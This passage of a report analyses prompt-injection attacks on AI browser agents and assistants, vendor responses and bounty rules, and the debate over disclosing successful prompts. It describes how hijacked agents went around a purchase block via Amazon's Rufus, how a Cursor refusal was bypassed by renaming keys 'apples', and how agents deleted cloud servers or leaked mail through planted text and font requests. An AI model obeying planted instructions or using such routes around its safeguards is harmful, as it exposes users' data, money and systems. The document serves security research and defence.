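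The second attack used Atlas to buy a tablet on Amazon and send it to the attacker. Atlas filled the cart and changed the delivery address, but OpenAI had blocked it from pressing the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get around the block and failed. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

OpenAI replied on 17 February, acknowledging "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and saying it was still working on resistance to such attacks. It did not dispute the report or call the behaviour intended, but it also did not promise a specific fix.

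Accounts of what happened next differ. Zenity wrote in August that "there is no patch", and SecurityWeek also described the findings as unpatched. According to Antipov, OpenAI confirmed that it had later strengthened Atlas and extended the same measures to the browser features in the ChatGPT app. These accounts could all be right, because OpenAI may have made the attacks harder without removing their cause. Retesting both attacks after the changes would help show how much they achieved.

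OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August, four days after Zenity published the details, according to the schedule in Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026). OpenAI directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, so it remains unclear whether its remaining browser agents would resist the same attacks.

### Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge: no published reply

The attacks on Google's and Microsoft's agents used localhost, the address at which a computer reaches programs running on itself. Developers often run databases and coding tools there with little protection because they assume outsiders cannot reach them, but an agent in the user's own browser can reach them.

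Zenity says Gemini gave the attacker control of the victim's whole computer through a coding notebook on the machine. It says Copilot in Edge corrupted a database through the database's administration tool, and Comet gave the attacker control of the computer through locally installed AI software. Zenity reported these attacks to Google, Microsoft and Perplexity.

A separate technique takes one click, by either the user or the agent, to plant false entries in the user's browsing history, which the agent later treats as facts about the user. Zenity used it to have Gemini delete live servers in a victim's Amazon cloud account and to have Copilot leak the user's browsing history. In Atlas, Zenity used it to add the attacker to a private source code repository. Zenity has published much less about the Gemini and Copilot attacks than about those on Claude and Atlas, so they are harder for outsiders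 to check.

Zenity's summary includes no reply from Google or Microsoft. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity notified all five companies before publication, and that some issued fixes while others argued that the behaviour "reflected intended functionality". CTech does not say which companies did which. Notebookcheck and Zenity's own account of the conference (Zenity, 2026) repeat the claim, also without naming the companies. All three are worded so similarly that they probably all come from Zenity.

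Google and Microsoft, whose replies are missing, may have given the "intended" answer, but Zenity may also have been describing Anthropic's decision to close a report as "Informative". Zenity also says that some vendors "patched quickly", although the only fixes it describes in detail are Perplexity's, and the first of those took 93 days.

Accounts of the localhost attacks differ on whether the vendors meant to allow localhost access. Bargury wrote in his talk abstract that Gemini and Edge "add untethered localhost access", which suggests that they did. According to Zenity's summary, both products tried to block localhost and the researchers got around the block. If that is right, the vendors would have a weak case for calling the behaviour intended.

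Another group of researchers also sent findings to these vendors. Their study of browser agents, described by the University of Washington, found that some agents mixed information from different websites, probably when they compressed their memories. Franziska Roesner, one of the researchers, described "really good exchanges" with Google and Microsoft.

| Vendor | Reply to Zenity | Reply to the University of Washington researchers |
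|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed one report as "Informative" and ruled the other ineligible | Did not respond |
| OpenAI | Acknowledged the risk, and later strengthened Atlas | Declined the report |
| Perplexity | Issued fixes for Comet | Declined the report |
| Google | None published | Held discussions |
| Microsoft | None published | Held discussions |

The two groups reported different problems, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, Perplexity fixed flaws that one group reported and declined the other group's report, which suggests that a single reply is a poor guide to a vendor's general policy. The university also says there is no clear way to solve the problems it found without limiting what the browsers can do. A vendor may therefore decline a report because it has no acceptable fix, even if it agrees that the risk is real.

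### What Microsoft's bounty rules cover

Whether a report is in scope for Microsoft's Copilot bounty depends on the product and the account. Since October 2025, Microsoft has listed Copilot Mode in Edge as eligible if the researcher tests it with a personal account. An attack on Copilot in Edge could therefore qualify, unlike one on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Bargury's bank-details attack would satisfy the rule that an injection must affect someone other than the attacker. But his 2024 slides also reproduced Copilot's system prompt, a kind of leak that the rules exclude even when the finding is accurate.

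Two other exclusions are ambiguous. Microsoft normally does not pay for flaws already known to the wider security community. Like the clause on broad mitigations, this could be read to cover all prompt injection or only repeats of a published attack. Microsoft also tells researchers to report any vulnerability in an OpenAI model to OpenAI. If an attack works because an OpenAI model follows planted text and Copilot gives that model access to private files, either company could cite the other's role.

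Microsoft pays up to $12,000 for a critical information disclosure, 50% more than for a critical prompt injection. A researcher whose prompt injection leaks another user's data therefore has a financial reason to describe it as an information disclosure, although Microsoft decides which category applies.

Microsoft has changed these terms repeatedly. It increased the awards in November 2024, began paying for moderate-severity flaws in February 2025, and removed the "model manipulation" category in September 2025 to match its severity classification for AI systems. A report can therefore qualify one year and not the next, even if the danger to users is the same.

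A report outside the Copilot programme may still earn a bounty under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy, which may explain how Zenity earned one for its attack on Copilot Studio.

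## Bargury's case against treating each prompt injection as a bug

On 29 April 2025, five days after Microsoft fixed the Copilot Studio attack, Bargury published the essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. Vendors had started asking researchers to report successful prompt injections privately. Bargury applauded the reporting programmes but thought private reports were the wrong response to most injections. He gave four reasons:

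1. Nobody can fix prompt injection.
2. Blocking one prompt gives false assurance. Another will surface, "often the same day the last one was blocked", and the word "fixed" makes defenders less alert.
3. Whatever an agent can do for its user, an attacker who hijacks it can do too. A more powerful agent is therefore a riskier one, and each vendor chooses how much risk to accept.
4. Companies cannot judge that risk without vivid examples, and vendors will not hold back powerful features without public scrutiny.

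Bargury concludes that researchers should share successful prompts openly, as defenders share malware. Windows is designed to run whatever programs people install, so nobody treats each new malicious program as a flaw in Windows or reports it privately to Microsoft. Instead, defenders publish the program's hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so others can block it.

Bargury would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, because a vendor can make a risky choice without realising it. A customer-service agent's architecture includes its ability to send customer records to any address, but not the wording of an emailed prompt that hijacks it.

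### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

Bargury's first premise has wide support, including from vendors. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of current language models and says detecting it with certainty is an unsolved research problem. Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that it has no deterministic fix, meaning one that works every time. Willison discusses an October 2025 paper in which 14 researchers found that attackers can get past published defences by adapting to them.

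OpenAI has been more hopeful. At its security conference in spring 2025, someone asked how people should deploy agents if even 99.999% protection would still let attackers in. Bargury (2025) recalls the speaker saying that nobody should deploy agents that can do real harm, and that some of OpenAI's research might solve prompt injection completely. Bargury wrote his notes from memory a couple of days later and warned that they were imperfect. By December, OpenAI expected some attacks on AI browsers to remain possible.

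But the premise is about models, and a vendor sells a whole system. Microsoft's researchers have developed FIDES, which they describe as a way of "deterministically preventing indirect prompt injection" in agents. It uses information-flow control, in which software labels data by its source and restricts what data from an untrusted source may influence. The software can treat everything the model produces after reading a stranger's email as suspect, regardless of what the model did with the email. Nvidia's Rich Harang summarised this rule, according to SC Media, as "Once tainted, always untrusted." However, an agent under this rule can do much less once it has read such an email.

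Bargury accepted the same distinction three months after his essay. In July 2025, he wrote for Zenity Labs that hard boundaries cannot apply to a model but can apply to the system around it. He said that only strict control of where data could go had prevented his team's zero-click attacks.

### What blocking one prompt achieves

In Zenity's attack on Cursor, a small change in wording was enough to get around a refusal. Simakov first asked the coding agent to find all the API keys in a repository, and it refused. She then asked it to find "apples", which she defined as any text beginning with the characters "eyj". Many login tokens begin that way, and Cursor collected them.

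In November 2025, seven months after Microsoft stopped Zenity's attack, the security company Capsule found another way to make a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to a stranger. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), a VentureBeat article, reports that Capsule typed instructions disguised as a system message into the comment field of a public form. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway.

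The attack by Capsule, which also sells agent security, shows that Microsoft's first fix left the agent able to send records to outsiders. It does not prove that a reworded email would have worked, because Capsule used a form where Zenity had used email, and the form's text may never have reached the filter that stopped Zenity. Similarly, Salesforce responded to an attack by another company, Noma Labs, by restricting its agents to trusted web addresses, and Capsule says it then got the data out by email.

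Bargury says that soft boundaries, his term for filters and for instructions to the model, are useful and work most of the time. Willison (2025) explains why "most of the time" is a poor standard in security by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query. Developers have a complete defence against SQL injection. If they make a mistake in applying it, they can correct the mistake and be fully protected again, but they have no equivalent fix for a filter that misses one attack in a hundred.

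Bargury's worry that the word "fixed" makes defenders careless is reasonable, but he offers no evidence for it. A vendor can avoid misleading defenders by saying exactly what it changed, without anyone publishing a prompt. OpenAI did this in its 2026 paper on data leaks through links. Embrace The Red points out that OpenAI claims to have restricted a route for stealing data, but doesn't claim to have stopped injection.

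### Limiting what a hijacker can do

The third premise holds for an unrestricted agent, but a vendor can decide what the agent may do without the user's approval. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it tries to design products so that a successful injection causes no harm, and that it does not rely on blocking every injection. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. After Rehberger showed that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route with ordinary software and then blocked some untrusted links.

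Thacker ranks the fixes for a similar case, in which an email tells an AI to send its summary of the inbox, including a login code, to an attacker's website. The safest fix is to stop the AI from making web requests. The next best is to ask the user before each request. Some vendors instead let the AI open only addresses that the user has supplied. The email could still hijack the model under any of these fixes, but the attacker would find it much harder to get the code.

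Judging from his July essay, Bargury would probably reply that vendors do not keep such limits for long. Hard boundaries make agents less useful, and he wrote that market pressure was leading vendors to remove them. His examples of such boundaries included Anthropic's early reluctance to let Claude browse the web and Microsoft's removal of links that Copilot had generated.

A later flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-24299, partly supports Bargury's case. Microsoft had stopped Copilot from loading images, but in 2025 it added a preview for web pages that Copilot wrote. Rehberger found that the preview removed ordinary images but still loaded fonts from his own server. He hid instructions in a shared Word document. When the user opened Copilot in the document and typed "hi there", it searched the mailbox for an email, put the contents in the address of a font on Rehberger's server and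 displayed the preview. The new feature had created another way to send data out after Microsoft blocked the first. But the flaw was an ordinary software fault that Microsoft could fix permanently.

Microsoft also assigned CVEs to EchoLeak and to Capsule's attack (CVE-2026-21520). It considers a prompt injection a vulnerability when the injection has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. In May 2026, it described vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents, that could let an attacker use a prompt injection to take control of the host computer, and the steps it had taken to address them (Microsoft, 2026). So Microsoft does not treat all prompt injections as out of scope, even though it regards the underlying risk as inherent.

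These CVEs are weaker evidence against Bargury's essay, because each attack relied on a fault in the architecture. Copilot's preview loaded fonts from strangers' servers, and Copilot Studio joined text from a public form directly to the agent's instructions. According to Willison, the EchoLeak attackers got past Microsoft's classifier by addressing their email to a human reader and never mentioning AI. But they also needed a gap in Copilot's link filter. Under Bargury's own rule, researchers should report faults like these privately.

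Other vendors have handled comparable reports differently. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) describes how researchers hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to steal keys. Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500, but none of them issued a CVE or a public advisory. Microsoft owns GitHub, so practice varies even within one corporate group. OpenAI has a separate Safety Bug Bounty for reports that carry real risk "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", including attacker text that reliably hijacks a user's agent.

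### What "by design" means

Bargury agrees with vendors that the risk comes from the design. "It's not a bug, it's a design choice. A tradeoff," he wrote in the April essay. In July he described a bypass of a soft boundary as "the system working as intended", which is close to what a vendor might write when closing a report.

Bargury has been less consistent about the word "vulnerability". In Zenity's March 2026 press release, he called PleaseFix a vulnerability but "not a bug". In the abstract for his 2026 talk, he denied that browser agents' capabilities are vulnerabilities, then two sentences later introduced PleaseFix as "a new vulnerability class". He seems to mean that the danger is real but no patch for a single prompt will remove it.

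Bargury objects to the choices vendors make. He wrote in April that users are "forced to live with" those choices, and his abstract accuses browser makers of intentionally dismantling decades of security protections. He has said much less about vendors who close a report as "by design" or "out of scope". Cursor told Zenity that its problem was a known issue and that users should connect only to trusted sources. Bargury published this reply in *Pwn the Enterprise* without comment.

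The Register's opinion piece attacks such replies. Its main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. Researchers repeatedly asked Anthropic to change a design that they said exposed up to 200,000 servers to takeover. Anthropic answered that the protocol worked as intended but conceded that "this design does not represent a secure default". Developers who used MCP had to protect their own products, and by April 2026 ten of those products had serious CVEs.

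Anthropic was candid about the design, and developers could act on what it told them. But admitting a risk does not settle who should reduce it. Microsoft also calls prompt injection inherent and still builds limits around it, whereas Anthropic's reply left that work to others. Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, compares companies that deploy AI to the Pope, who accepts the danger of being close to people because his mission requires it. Miessler argues that accepting a danger is different from "writing it off as background noise".

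Bargury's premises also imply, though his essay does not say so, that a vendor that calls the behaviour intended and plans no change no longer has the usual reason for asking researchers to delay publication.

### The comparison with malware

Bargury's comparison fits best where customers install something themselves. Developers extend their AI agents with "skills", packages of instructions and code that they download from public registries. In its account of Black Hat, Zenity (2026) describes attackers who copied legitimate skills, waited for the copies to gain a good reputation, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. The affected family of skills had more than a million installs. Zenity now runs AI Total, a free service that runs a skill in an isolated environment full of bait and records what it does. Antivirus companies have long tested suspicious programs in much the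 same way.

Microsoft cannot remove a malicious program from every Windows computer, so thousands of other defenders need to know how to recognise it. But the vendor of an assistant like Copilot can repair it centrally. Customers who read a published attack prompt can disconnect a service or add a filter, but they cannot repair Copilot themselves.

Defenders can share a hash without handing over the malware, as Bargury notes when he writes that they share malware, "or rather its hash". A prompt has no equally useful fingerprint, because changing one word produces a new hash, and publishing the text gives everyone the attack. Malware samples also tend to come from attacks already under way. Zenity writes its own prompts, so publishing one before a fix would be closer to releasing new malware than to reporting it.

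The prompt might then work for months. Rehberger reported the font leak on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026, 140 days later. Capsule's attack took Microsoft 52 days to fix.

A published prompt would probably save attackers work, because Bargury's team needed repeated attempts to get the Comet and Atlas attacks right. That weakens one answer Bargury could give, that attackers can easily write their own prompts. He could argue more convincingly that secrecy harms users. For those 140 days, Copilot's users did not know that a shared Word document could leak their email, and some would have been more careful if they had.

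In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler quotes an opponent who shares Bargury's first premise, that nobody can patch these attacks, but draws the opposite conclusion, that publishing a successful prompt makes everyone less safe. Miessler replies that defenders still benefit from knowing how real attacks work, since they can add imperfect controls. The decision to publish a particular prompt therefore depends on whether defenders or attackers would gain more from it, not on whether prompt injection can be fixed.

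More than 800 people entered Microsoft's public contest to get past prompt injection defences, and Microsoft released the resulting collection of over 370,000 prompts. This gives defenders and researchers examples to study, with less risk than publishing a new attack on a customer's agent.

The fourth premise, that people need to see demonstrations, does not require publishing prompts either. A video of Copilot giving out a criminal's bank details is vivid enough without showing the hidden text. But publicity does not guarantee a fix. A year after his 2024 talk on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Bargury reported that the attacks he had presented still worked.

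### How Bargury handles his own findings

Bargury has been more cautious in practice than in his essay. Zenity had reported the Copilot Studio attack before he wrote the essay, but afterwards the company also privately reported its attacks on Comet, Claude in Chrome, Atlas and Workspace Agents. His August 2025 list includes a $1,111 bounty from OpenAI as well as the one from Microsoft.

The distinction between prompts and architecture explains much of this. Comet's access to local files was an architectural fault, as was the link that let a stranger give orders to OpenAI's agent builder. The Copilot Studio report also described an architectural fault, since the agent would email customer records to anyone, though Microsoft responded mainly by filtering the prompt.

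It does not explain every disclosure decision. In the Gemini attack, the assistant repeated false bank details from a planted message. No data left the account, and the attack only required the model to treat the message as true. That looks like the kind of prompt Bargury wanted researchers to share at once, yet Zenity reported it privately and waited more than 90 days to publish it. Zenity also held back its attack on Claude in Chrome for over seven months, although Bargury thinks Anthropic deliberately chose to give Claude the power that the attack exploited. He may think customers deserve some protection while a vendor decides what to do.

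Zenity also has business reasons to stay on good terms with vendors. Enterprise Security Tech reports that Zenity works with Microsoft to add "hard boundaries" to Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, so Bargury's company sells the remedy he recommends.

Zenity's commercial interest cannot explain the first premise, since Microsoft accepts it too, despite having a commercial reason to promise a cure. Open sharing does not obviously favour Zenity either, because competitors could use its prompts to improve their own filters. The interest matters more when Bargury or Zenity judges how well a vendor's fix worked.
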